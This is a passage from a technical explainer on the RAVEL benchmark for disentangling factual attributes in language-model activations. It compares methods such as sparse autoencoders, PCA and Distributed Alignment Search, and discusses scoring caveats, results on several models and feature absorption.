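Attribute prompts stop just before an attribute's value, as in "Paris is in the continent of", for the model to complete. Some begin with an example for the model to follow, and others are formatted like part of a data file. Entity prompts, which Huang and colleagues took from Wikipedia, contain an entity's name but don't call for any attribute, as in "Tokyo is a large city".

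If a model does not know which continent a city is in, a wrong answer after an edit reveals little about the edit. Huang and colleagues therefore kept only the entities and templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate. For cities, this left 800 entities and 90 templates. Average accuracy was 97.1% for cities and between 94.3% and 96.4% for the other entity types. They counted a latitude or longitude as correct if it was within 2 of the true value. The results therefore describe the facts that Llama2-7B knows best, and a different model needs its own selection.

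There are two test settings. In the Entity setting, half the entities are for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test, while the templates stay the same. This tests whether a country feature found with some cities also works for others. In the Context setting, the templates are split in the same proportions and the entities stay the same, which tests whether the feature works with new wording.

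In the Context setting, a probe can succeed by memorisation. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from layer 7. On unseen templates, the probes were almost perfect for every attribute. On unseen entities, accuracy was 78% for a city's country, 60% for its language and 0% for a verb's past tense. A probe can memorise the past tense of each verb in its training data, but this doesn't help with new verbs.

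### Swapping a feature between two cities

An interchange intervention uses two prompts. The base prompt asks the question, and the source prompt supplies the new value of the feature. Suppose the base is "Paris is in the continent of", the source is "Tokyo is a large city" and the experimenter has a proposed continent feature. The experimenter then takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and record the activation at "Tokyo" in a chosen layer.
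2. Run the model on the base prompt up to the same layer and take the activation at "Paris".
3. Apply the featurizer to both activations.
4. Copy the coordinates that make up the continent feature from Tokyo's list to Paris's, leaving the others alone.
5. Apply the inverse of the featurizer, put the result back into the base run and let the model finish its answer.

If the feature is a linear subspace, steps 3 to 5 amount to a short formula, which appears in Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, a study of automated ways to find such features:

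h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

The rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. For example, if R has the single row (0.6, 0.8), a base activation of (2, 1) has a reading of 2 along that direction, and a source activation of (0, 5) has a reading of 4. The formula multiplies the direction by the difference, 2, and adds the result to the base, giving (3.2, 2.6). This new activation has the source's reading of 4 along the direction, while the reading along the perpendicular direction is unchanged from the base.

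The correct answer after the swap depends on which attribute the feature is supposed to encode. The table shows the correct answers in RAVEL when Tokyo is the source and the questions are about Paris.

| Feature swapped | Country question | Continent question | Language question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | Europe | French |
| Continent | France | Asia | French |
| Language | France | Europe | Japanese |

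The source prompt does not have to ask about the attribute. In an example from the project's code repository, Huang and colleagues pair a base prompt asking for Tokyo's country with a source text that ends "in what is now southern Vancouver". The next word in the source text is "Island", but the correct answer after a country swap is "Canada", so transferring only the word that the model was about to produce would fail. The swapped feature has to contain Vancouver's country in a form that the model can use to answer the question, which appears only in the base prompt.

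An experimenter could also set a feature to an arbitrary value, but most such values never occur on real inputs, so the model's response might reveal little about its normal behaviour. An interchange intervention instead uses a value that the model computed. The combination of values can still be new to the model, since no real city has Tokyo's country and all of Paris's other attributes.

The same operation can test other hypotheses about a model's internal steps. Mueller and colleagues apply it to addition. If a model keeps track of whether to carry a one, replacing that feature's value in "17+25" with its value from "30+47", which involves no carry, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

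### Cause, Isolation and Disentangle

Let A be the attribute that a feature F is supposed to carry, E the base entity and E′ the source entity. RAVEL defines three scores, in which "share" means the share of test pairs:

Cause(A) = share in which the answer about A is the value of A for E′

Isolation(A) = average, over every other attribute B, of the share in which the answer about B is still the value of B for E

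Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Isolation(A)]

The score for an entity type is the average of Disentangle over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types.

An invented example with three attributes and four pairs of cities shows the calculation. The experimenter swaps a proposed country feature, so the country should change while the continent and language stay the same.

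| Base city | Source city | Country answer | Continent answer | Language answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Tokyo | Japan (correct) | Europe (correct) | Japanese (wrong) |
| Cairo | Lima | Peru (correct) | Africa (correct) | Arabic (correct) |
| Madrid | Seoul | South Korea (correct) | Asia (wrong) | Korean (wrong) |
| Toronto | Rome | Canada (wrong) | North America (correct) | English (correct) |

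Cause is 3/4, or 75%. The continent stays the same in three of four cases and the language in two, so Isolation is the average of 75% and 50%, which is 62.5%. Disentangle is the average of 75% and 62.5%, or about 69%.

For a city, Disentangle weights the target attribute as much as the other five combined. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which studies Llama-3.1-8B on RAVEL's cities, uses a similar balance in training. To find a language feature, it samples five pairs that test language for every one that tests another attribute.

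### Why scores start near 50%

If the feature is empty, the swap copies nothing and the model answers every question as it normally would. Cause is then close to zero, because the model's answer for the country of Paris never changes to Japan, and Isolation equals the model's ordinary accuracy. If that accuracy were perfect, Disentangle would be 50%.

Huang and colleagues did not report a score for an empty feature, but their accuracy figures give a good estimate. Accuracy for cities is 97.1%, so an empty feature would score about half that, or 49%. Accuracy averages 95.4% over the five entity types, so an empty feature would score about 48% overall. The exact figure depends on the test pairs. For instance, if both cities in a pair are on the same continent, the unchanged answer for continent also matches the source and counts towards Cause.

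At the other extreme, the swap could replace the whole activation. If this turned Paris into Tokyo for every question, Cause would be 100%, Isolation would be 0% and Disentangle would again be 50%. Huang and colleagues tested this and found Disentangle scores of 40.5% in the Entity setting and 39.5% in the Context setting.

These are below 50% because some answers match neither city. Replacing the whole activation is the same edit whatever the target attribute. Averaged over attributes, Cause is therefore the share of answers that match the source, and Isolation is the share that match the base. In the Entity setting the two shares add up to 81%, so at least about a fifth of answers matched neither. Some of those answers are probably about facts that Llama2-7B gets wrong without any edit.

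A feature between these extremes can also score 50%. Suppose a swap changes every attribute together for 30% of city pairs and changes nothing for the rest. Cause is then 30%, Isolation is 70% and Disentangle is 50%. Disentangle would still be 50% if the swap changed the attributes for any other percentage of pairs. To score well above 50%, a feature has to change its own attribute more often than it changes the others.

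Several individual results in Huang and colleagues' appendix are close to one extreme or the other. The table shows four from the Entity setting. Differential binary masking (DBM) selects neurons using labels for the output expected after a swap.

| Method and attribute | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBM, size of a physical object | 2.0% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| PCA, past tense of a verb | 95.3% | 4.6% | 50.0% |
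| SAE, language of a city | 5.0% | 91.8% | 48.4% |
| SAE, country of a city | 70.0% | 40.4% | 55.2% |

The DBM feature for size and the PCA feature for past tense have the same Disentangle score, although the first does almost nothing and the second changes nearly everything about the verb. The SAE's language feature scores 48.4%, but its isolation rate of 91.8% is not evidence that it separates language from country, because it rarely changes language either. The SAE's country feature has a larger effect, but it also changes the other attributes more than half the time.

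A score near 50% is therefore close to the score for no separation, and does not mean that half of the attributes are separated. A score of 60% is only a fifth of the way from 50% to 100%. Scores below about 48% are worse than leaving the model alone, but a feature with such a score may still change its target attribute quite often, so the Cause and Isolation scores are needed to tell what a feature does.

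The way researchers choose a feature's size can also lead to extreme results. Larger features generally have higher Cause and lower Isolation. Huang and colleagues tried several sizes for each method and kept the one with the highest Disentangle score on the validation data. If a method fails to separate two attributes, making its feature larger raises Cause about as much as it lowers Isolation. Small differences in score may then determine whether the chosen feature changes almost nothing or almost everything.

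Repeated runs of the SAEBench version show a similar trade-off. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points for Cause but 0.1 for Disentangle. Because Disentangle is the average of Cause and Isolation, Isolation must have moved by nearly the same amount as Cause in the opposite direction. The seed changed how much the intervention altered but had little effect on how well it separated the attributes.

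### When one attribute determines another

If swapping Tokyo's country into Paris also leads the model to place Paris in Asia, the new continent is consistent with the new country, but RAVEL counts the change as a failure of Isolation. If the source city is always on a different continent and the country swap always succeeds, Cause is 100%. When the continent changes with the country but the other four attributes stay the same, Isolation is 4/5, or 80%, and Disentangle, the average of Cause and Isolation, is 90%. If language and time zone change as well, Isolation falls to 40% and Disentangle to 70%. A model that also updated latitude and longitude would have a Disentangle score of 50%, even though its answers would consistently describe a city in Japan.

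In RAVEL, a city's time zone is likely to change with its continent because most time zone values begin with the name of a continent, as in "Europe/Paris" for Paris.

The penalty is larger when there are fewer attributes. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) uses only country and continent, so continent is the only attribute that must stay the same when the country is swapped. If the continent always changes with the country, the country feature scores 50% instead of 90%.

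Each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense, so someone who knows the past tense can identify the verb, and with it the definition, pronunciation and singular. To change the past tense from "sealed" to "expanded" while leaving the singular as "seals", the model would have to treat one verb as two. Huang and colleagues tested seven methods, including four that learned from the outputs expected after a swap, and none averaged above 52% on unseen verbs. This result is consistent with the attributes being inseparable, though the methods may also have failed to generalise to new verbs.

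However, the model might look up the continent of Paris separately instead of inferring it from the country, in which case an edit could change either answer alone. The method with the highest overall score found a continent feature with a Cause of 69.2% and an Isolation of 92.1% on unseen cities. Isolation averages over five attributes, so the country must have stayed the same in at least 60% of tests, even if the other four attributes never changed. This suggests that Llama2-7B can often output a new continent with the old country, although pairs of cities on the same continent may account for some of these cases.

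Attributes can also be hard to separate when neither determines the other. Huang and colleagues found that country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude, whereas language and continent could be separated. A city's latitude does not determine its longitude, but both are written as numbers in the same format. All five methods that used labels to find features had difficulty with the same pairs, even though their training objectives differed. This suggests that the difficulty comes from Llama2-7B, but those methods all swapped either neurons or linear subspaces, so they could share a limitation.

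Nobody has measured the highest score that a given model allows. Huang and colleagues argue that failing to separate two attributes can be informative about how the model organises its knowledge, but that interpretation requires ruling out that a better featurizer would have separated them. Mueller, Lee and colleagues, in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, make the broader criticism that evaluations of features often assume that concepts are independent, which may not be true in practice.

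### One token at one layer

A city's name may occupy several tokens (words or word fragments), and Huang and colleagues changed only the activation at the last one. If the model split "Paris" into "Par" and "is", for example, they edited the activation at "is". They chose this position because earlier research suggested that information about the whole name accumulates at the last token, and they describe the choice as a simplification to establish baseline results.

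Sun and colleagues point out that this assumption does not hold for every entity. Their method learns which tokens to swap as well as which subspace. In one of their examples, it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris". Both are the last tokens of their names, but the method can also select other tokens.

Changing only the last token of the name can affect both scores. If later positions also read the country from an earlier part of the name, swapping a correct country feature at the last token may not change the answer. This lowers Cause, so a low Cause score may mean that the feature is incomplete at this position. If later positions read the language from that earlier part, the language answer may stay the same even though the swap overwrote the language at the last token, which raises Isolation.

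The measured separation also depends on which layer is edited, since each swap changes only one. If the edit is in a late layer, the model may already have retrieved the answer, because positions later in the prompt can read from the layers below. If it is in an early layer, the model may not yet have worked out the attributes from the name. Huang and colleagues used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types. For the country feature found by their best method, Isolation rose from about 50% at layer 8 to about 80% at layer 16.

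## How do methods with and without labels rank on this test?

Huang and colleagues ran seven methods on Llama2-7B. PCA and a sparse autoencoder, which built their features without labels, had the lowest overall scores. Methods that learned from the outputs expected after a swap had the highest. Later tests on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 mostly produced the same ranking, although a 2026 study reports an unsupervised method that is often competitive with supervised ones.

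### Features from activations and attribute labels

Every method started from the same 4,096 numbers, the activation at the last token of the entity's name. For PCA, Huang and colleagues rescaled each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 and computed the principal components. To find which components made up the country feature, they trained a linear classifier to predict country from all the components. An L1 penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero, and the components whose weights stayed above a threshold became the feature. These were largely the components with the greatest variance. For most attributes, the largest set of components they tried scored highest.

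The team used the same kind of classifier to select latents from the sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each entity type, they trained the SAE on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, each mentioning an entity from the training set. That is very little data by later standards; Chanin trained some of his SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens.

The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses attribute labels to build the feature itself. It sets two learners against each other:

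min over θ, max over W: CE(θᵀ(I − WᵀW)h, A_E)

The rows of W are k perpendicular directions of length 1, and (I − WᵀW)h is the activation h with those directions removed. Training adjusts the linear classifier θ to predict the attribute's value A_E from what is left, and adjusts W to make that prediction as bad as possible. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that θ gives to the correct value. The removed subspace is the feature. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions. For attributes that a linear classifier could predict accurately, 32 or 128 usually worked best.

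RLAP's training doesn't use the model's answers. RLAP finds directions from which a linear classifier can predict the country, but its loss doesn't depend on whether later layers use those directions.

### Features from the expected answers

The remaining methods learn from counterfactual labels, which state what the model should output after a swap.

Differential binary masking (DBM) leaves the neurons as they are and learns which ones to swap. It gives each neuron a number m and computes a blend of the two activations:

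h_new = (1 − σ(m/T)) h_base + σ(m/T) h_source

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training gradually lowers the temperature T, which pushes each neuron towards being fully swapped or fully kept. For example, a neuron with m = 0.02 takes 88% of its value from the source when T is 0.01, and almost all of it when T is 0.001. The loss is the cross-entropy of the expected answer plus an L1 penalty on the mask, which discourages large features.

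Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), by Geiger and colleagues, learns k perpendicular directions and swaps the activation's readings along them. Its loss for an attribute A is

L_Cause(A) = CE(answer about A after the swap, A_E′)

where A_E′ is the source entity's value. Training adjusts the directions until the model gives the source's value as often as possible. The language model itself does not change, but each training step has to pass gradients back through it. With 128 directions, this took about 50 seconds for every 1,000 swaps. A pass over 100,000 stored activations took the SAE about 100 seconds.

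The DAS loss covers only the Cause score, so it does not discourage a country feature that also changes the language. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds a term for each of the other attributes:

L_Disentangle(A) = L_Cause(A) + average over every other attribute B of CE(answer about B after the swap, B_E)

Here B_E is the base entity's value, which should survive the swap. Multi-task DBM (MDBM) makes the same addition to DBM.

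Suppose two candidate country features give these probabilities to the correct answers after Tokyo's value replaces that of Paris.

| Candidate | Japan | Europe | French | DAS loss | MDAS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.72 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

DAS favours X, which is more likely to produce "Japan". MDAS favours Y because X usually changes the language as well.

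A toy model shows why the choice of training signal matters even when the network stores attributes separately. Let an activation be h = (c, l), where c is +1 for France and −1 for Japan, and l is +1 for French and −1 for Japanese. Suppose country and language match in 90% of the training cities. Paris is (1, 1) and Tokyo is (−1, −1). Replacing Paris's second coordinate with Tokyo's gives (1, −1), which represents France and Japanese, the correct result of a language swap.

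- PCA returns the two diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), because the activations vary most along the first of them. Both mix country with language.
- RLAP, with language labels and one direction to remove, chooses (0.62, 0.78). Removing the language axis alone would still let the classifier guess the language from the country. Swapping along RLAP's direction turns Paris into (−0.76, −1.20), which means Japan and Japanese.
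- DAS can reach the lowest possible loss by swapping the language axis alone or by swapping both axes, since both produce "Japanese" every time.
- MDAS has its lowest loss only when the swap leaves the country axis alone.

### Results on Llama2-7B

The table gives the Disentangle scores, averaged over the five entity types. Full replacement swaps the whole activation whatever the target.

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen templates | Labels used |
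|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | Counterfactual |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | Counterfactual |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | Counterfactual |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | Counterfactual |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | Attribute |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | None for the featurizer |
| Full replacement | 40.5 | 39.5 | None |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | None for the featurizer |

On unseen entities, the SAE is 0.2 points behind RLAP. Huang and colleagues report a single test run per method, so a difference this small could easily be noise. Both scores are close to the roughly 48% that an empty feature would get. PCA scores about the same as full replacement, which fits with its tendency to select large features.

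The difference between RLAP and DAS is much larger, with DAS ahead by 7.7 points on unseen entities and 6.4 on unseen templates. Both return a linear subspace, so comparing them shows fairly directly how much the type of label matters. RLAP's continent feature shows how its training signal can fall short. A linear probe could read the continent of an unseen city from layer 7 with 96% accuracy, but swapping RLAP's continent feature at layer 16 produced the source's continent in only 21% of tests.

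Counterfactual labels helped less when the feature had to consist of whole neurons. DBM scored 3.4 points higher than RLAP on unseen entities but 1.1 points lower on unseen templates. With the multi-task loss, learned directions scored 6.4 points higher than neurons on unseen entities and 11.7 points higher on unseen templates. MDAS's high score therefore depends on its use of learned directions as well as its labels.

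The averages also hide large differences between entity types. These are the scores on unseen entities:

| Entity type | SAE | RLAP | DBM | DAS | MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 52.8 | 48.9 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| Nobel laureate | 48.2 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 55.5 | 60.8 |
| Verb | 48.1 | 41.9 | 43.4 | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| Physical object | 52.7 | 50.6 | 54.4 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Occupation | 41.1 | 46.9 | 48.3 | 51.8 | 56.0 |

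The SAE beat RLAP on cities, verbs and physical objects, and lost to it on laureates and occupations. MDAS was 20.6 points ahead of the SAE on cities but only 1.4 on verbs, where no method did well. Its feature for a verb's past tense had a Cause of 1.2% and an Isolation of 88.4%, so it changed almost nothing. DAS showed the opposite pattern, with a Cause of 92.0% and an Isolation of 11.9%.

### Country and language, latitude and longitude

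The results for unseen cities show what the additional loss terms in MDAS achieve.

| Attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Isolation | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

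MDAS has lower Cause than DAS for every attribute, by 15.9 points on average, but its Isolation is 38.5 points higher. With DAS, a swap aimed at any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the time zone. MDAS removed most of these side effects.

No method trained on labels, not even MDAS, fully separated country from language or latitude from longitude. A high average Isolation can hide this. The MDAS country feature has an Isolation of 82.7%, about 14 points below the model's normal accuracy on cities. If language were the only other attribute affected by swapping this feature, the swap would have to change the language in roughly 70% of tests to lower Isolation that much.

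Language was even harder to change alone on unseen templates. DAS changed it in 54.0% of tests (Cause), with an Isolation of 27.7%. MDAS raised Isolation to 90.3%, largely because it tended to leave all the attributes unchanged, including language, which it changed in only 20.0% of tests.

Separation also grew across layers. In the earliest layers, the MDAS country feature did not carry over to unseen cities, so its Cause score was low. Cause was fairly high from layer 8, and Isolation then rose, bringing the combined score to its peak at layer 16. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually separates the attributes. However, swaps in later layers may also score higher on Isolation because they come too late to change some answers.

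### Four public SAEs on GPT-2 small

Huang and colleagues trained their own small SAE for the Llama2-7B comparison. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger tested four SAEs that other groups had published. OpenAI's is a TopK SAE, and Joseph Bloom's has the standard design. Apollo Research trained the other two to preserve the model's final output as well as the activation, and trained one of them to preserve the activations in later layers too.

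GPT-2 small answers far fewer factual questions correctly than Llama2-7B, so each prompt began with five examples. The researchers kept only cities whose names are single tokens and whose country and continent the model correctly identified. This left 40 cities, and pairing them gave 1,600 swaps for each of the two attributes. They randomly split the swaps into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Features therefore did not have to work on new cities, which made this test easier than the one on Llama2-7B.

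DBM selected the SAE latents using counterfactual labels instead of a classifier. For a baseline, it selected neurons the same way. DAS learned its own directions from the same labels, which gave an estimate of what was achievable. The table gives the Disentangle scores.

| Feature space | Layer 1: country | Layer 1: continent | Layer 5: country | Layer 5: continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
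| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE (output) | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE (output and later layers) | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

Only the OpenAI SAE scored about as well as the neurons, and all the SAEs scored well below DAS. The DAS scores show that GPT-2 small has linear subspaces that carry country and continent separately. An SAE whose latents spanned those subspaces could have scored just as well. DAS did worse after layer 7, which Chaudhary and Geiger attribute to the model moving knowledge about the city away from the city's token.

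The neuron baseline may not separate country from continent. Its mask swapped about 88% of neurons when the target was country and 12% when it was continent. The country answer came out as intended in 96% to 98% of tests, but the continent answer did so in only 46% to 49%. Swapping every neuron for country and none for continent would produce the same pattern if the two cities shared a continent slightly less than half the time. A score of about 72 could therefore be the level of a trivial feature. If so, the OpenAI SAE would also be at that level at layer 1, where its pattern is nearly the same.

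Poor reconstruction probably explains part of the other SAEs' results. The researchers also replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction without swapping any latents. At layer 1, on the prompts for the country test, the model then answered correctly 95% of the time with the OpenAI SAE, 56% with Bloom's, and 1% with the Apollo SAE that was also trained to match later layers. The 1% is hard to reconcile with the swapping result for the same Apollo SAE, where 86% of country answers came out as intended, so one of the measurements may be faulty.

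### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes RAVEL's cities, with country, continent and language as the target attributes. Half the test prompts are about the attribute that should change, and half are about one that should stay the same. The score is the share of answers that are as expected, so it balances the two requirements much as Disentangle does. Half the source prompts are about a different attribute than the base prompt, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that contain a city.

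MIB uses larger published SAEs, Gemma Scope for Gemma-2-2B and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. As in the GPT-2 study, DBM selects the neurons, principal components or latents. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and kept the better one. The table gives each method's score at its best layer, with Gemma first and Llama second.

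| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 / 83 | 67 / 64 | 70 / 70 |
| Neurons with DBM | 71 / 80 | 65 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| SAE with DBM | 72 / 72 | 56 / 57 | 59 / 57 |
| PCA with DBM | 70 / 74 | 53 / 54 | 56 / 57 |
| Full replacement | 62 / 62 | 57 / 53 | 56 / 57 |

DAS scores highest in every column. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons. On Gemma, the SAE scores one point higher than neurons for continent and language but nine points lower for country. On Llama, it scores lower for all three. Using the SAE's country feature on Gemma or its language feature on Llama does no better than replacing the whole activation.

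The SAE did worse still on multiple-choice questions, which test a different kind of variable. Each prompt contains a fact such as "A box is brown", followed by four lettered colours. Mueller and colleagues suppose that the model first computes the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. To separate these steps, they use a source prompt with a different answer position and different letters. After the swap, the model should output the base prompt's letter at the source's answer position if only the position was transferred, or the source's answer letter if the letter itself was transferred.

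For the position variable, the SAE's best-layer score was 65% on both models. Neurons scored 84% on Gemma and 73% on Llama, and DAS scored 93% and 91%. Even full replacement beat the SAE, at 77% and 68%. If an SAE reconstructed activations perfectly, selecting all its latents would be equivalent to full replacement. The SAE's lower score therefore suggests that its reconstruction was poor or that DBM failed to find a good mask.

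DAS did not score highest on every task. On school science questions, neurons outscored it at the best layer for the answer variable, by 99% to 94% on Gemma and 100% to 99% on Llama. On two-digit addition, where the target variable was whether to carry a one, DAS scored 35% on Gemma, while the other trained methods scored 43% or 44%. Mueller and colleagues regard all the Gemma results on addition as chance. They suggest that the model may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear features cannot capture.

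Later methods that learn from labels raised the scores on RAVEL further. Sun and colleagues reported a new best result for Llama3-8B with their method, HyperDAS. In the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, Hirlimann and colleagues submitted two variants of DAS that use non-linear functions during training. On Llama 3.1, the simpler variant scored 89% for continent, 79% for country and 79% for language, compared with 83%, 64% and 70% for ordinary DAS. The task's organisers warn that more expressive methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

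### Reruns from 2026

These rankings date from 2024 and 2025, and researchers have since rerun parts of the tests. *PLOT* (2026) repeated MIB's multiple-choice task on Gemma-2-2B, using activations at the last token and averaging over five random seeds. With DBM selecting the features, the SAE scored 75.6% and PCA 85.7%. Full DAS was the most accurate method, but a version that first narrows down where to search scored 87.5% in about 25 minutes, roughly a twentieth of the time.

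The ten-point gap between PCA and the SAE is too large to be seed noise, since the SAE's score had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) found similarly small variation across three runs of its own method on the position variable. The results were all within 0.9 points of their average, about as much as a single test pair changes the score. That study also scores a random subspace with as many dimensions as the DAS feature, which shows how much a swap of that size achieves by chance.

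*From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports the result that least fits the earlier ranking. It uses a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that divides the activations into regions and gives each region its own small set of directions. The model learns these without labels, and DBM then selects the parts that match an attribute. On MIB's versions of RAVEL and the multiple-choice task, this method consistently beat the unsupervised baselines and was often competitive with the supervised methods. This suggests that the poor results of PCA and SAEs don't apply to all unsupervised featurizers.

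However, the mixture was trained on MIB's own training prompts, whereas Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are general-purpose SAEs, so some of the mixture's advantage may come from more relevant data. Its scores are also from the validation split, while the benchmark's leaderboard uses a private test set.

Newer SAE results mostly come from SAEBench's version of RAVEL, usually on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin measured a Disentangle score of 70.6% for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. One configuration in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) averaged 71.7% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The 1.1-point difference is little more than that standard deviation, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

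More training data did not help much either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with 64,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and found RAVEL scores between about 61% and 66%. In one series, the score was 65.7% with a training budget of 5 million and 64.1% with 500 million. These SAEs had about 900 to 1,400 latents active per input, far more than the 40 that Nelson and colleagues allowed, so the result may not apply to sparser SAEs.

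Scores around 70% are not directly comparable to the much lower 48.6% that Huang and colleagues found for their SAE, because they come from a different language model and a different version of the test. Mueller and colleagues point out that SAEBench scores only SAEs. Its results can show whether one SAE beats another, but not whether SAEs now perform as well as neurons or DAS.

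## Why do learned features fail to line up with human attributes?

A published SAE can have thousands of latents with clear descriptions and still do no better than neurons at changing a city's country without changing its other attributes. One reason is that latents tend to represent single values, such as France, while RAVEL tests whole attributes, such as country. The training objective also distorts what the latents represent, and how much depends on the number of latents and how many can fire at once.

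### A latent for France, a test for country

Suppose an SAE has one latent for each country. To change Paris's country to Tokyo's, an interchange intervention has to copy both the France latent, which is zero for Tokyo, and the Japan latent, which is active. If the country feature contains only the Japan latent, the edited activation places Paris in both countries, and if it contains only the France latent, the activation has no country. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) describes the same difficulty with latents that record whether the previous word was "John" or "Mary".

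A country feature that works for every pair of cities therefore needs at least one latent for each of RAVEL's 158 countries, and labelled swaps can identify a country's latent only if that country occurs in the training pairs. A linear subspace avoids this because every country can have its own position within the same few dimensions. Copying the subspace then replaces the old value with the new one in a single step.

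In practice the number of latents is much larger than 158. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used SAEBench's version of RAVEL to select country latents from three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. Binary masking selected 12,900 latents from a standard ReLU SAE, 3,654 from a Matryoshka SAE (a nested design described below) and 2,828 from a TopK SAE. Even the smallest set has about 18 latents per country. These counts probably overstate how many latents a swap needs, because more than half the latents selected from the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs had a measurable effect in fewer than eight of the sampled contexts.

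Numerical attributes such as latitude raise a similar problem. According to Hoang and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) show that an SAE can represent a continuous shape with latents that each cover a small region of it. If each latent covers a narrow band of latitudes, the latitude feature has to include every band.

### Feature absorption

Some latents do not fire on inputs that fit their description. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short". They call this "feature absorption" and trace it to the sparsity penalty.

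The word "short" always starts with S, so a factor for "short" never occurs without the factor for "starts with S". Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". The activation for "short" is then s + t. An SAE that keeps the factors apart represents it with two latents, each with value 1. With absorption, the "short" latent could instead add s + t by itself while the S latent stays inactive on this word. Both reconstructions are exact, but absorption needs only one active latent.

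The proof by Chanin and colleagues covers everything between these extremes. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- The S latent's encoder direction is s − δt, so its value on "short" is 1 − δ.
- The "short" latent has value 1 and adds t + δs.
- Together they rebuild (1 − δ)s + t + δs = s + t, whatever δ is.
- The sum of the latent values on "short" is 2 − δ.

Any increase in δ lowers the penalty without affecting reconstruction, until the S latent is silent at δ = 1.

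The reduction in active latents depends on how often the specific factor occurs. In the toy experiment, the general factor is on in 25% of inputs and the specific factor in 5%, always together with the general one. Separate latents give an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input for these two factors. Full absorption gives 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, a sixth less. The proof lets the "short" latent's decoder column grow to length 1.41. If the column must keep length 1, the latent's value must be 1.41, so the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41. This reduction is smaller, but absorption still gives a lower penalty than separate latents.

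Training results matched the proof. An SAE with four latents recovered four independent factors perfectly. When a specific factor occurred only alongside a more general one, the general factor's latent stopped firing when both were present, and the specific factor's latent direction became the sum of the two factors' directions. The general latent was still partly suppressed when the specific factor occurred without the general one 5% of the time. Its value was 0.67 when both factors were present, compared with 1.00 when the general factor was present alone.

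Being in France implies being in Europe, just as being the word "short" implies starting with S. As an earlier section showed, the data do not determine how much of the Europe direction belongs in the France latent, and the sparsity penalty favours including it. Swapping the France latent would then also remove Europe from Paris, which lowers Isolation for country. The Europe latent would not activate on Paris, so swapping it could not remove Europe, which lowers Cause for continent.

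### Evidence from first letters

Chanin and colleagues chose spelling because the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few completed examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and took activations at the word itself. They compared linear probes for the 26 letters with the closest-matching latents in public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. None of the SAEs performed as well as the probes.

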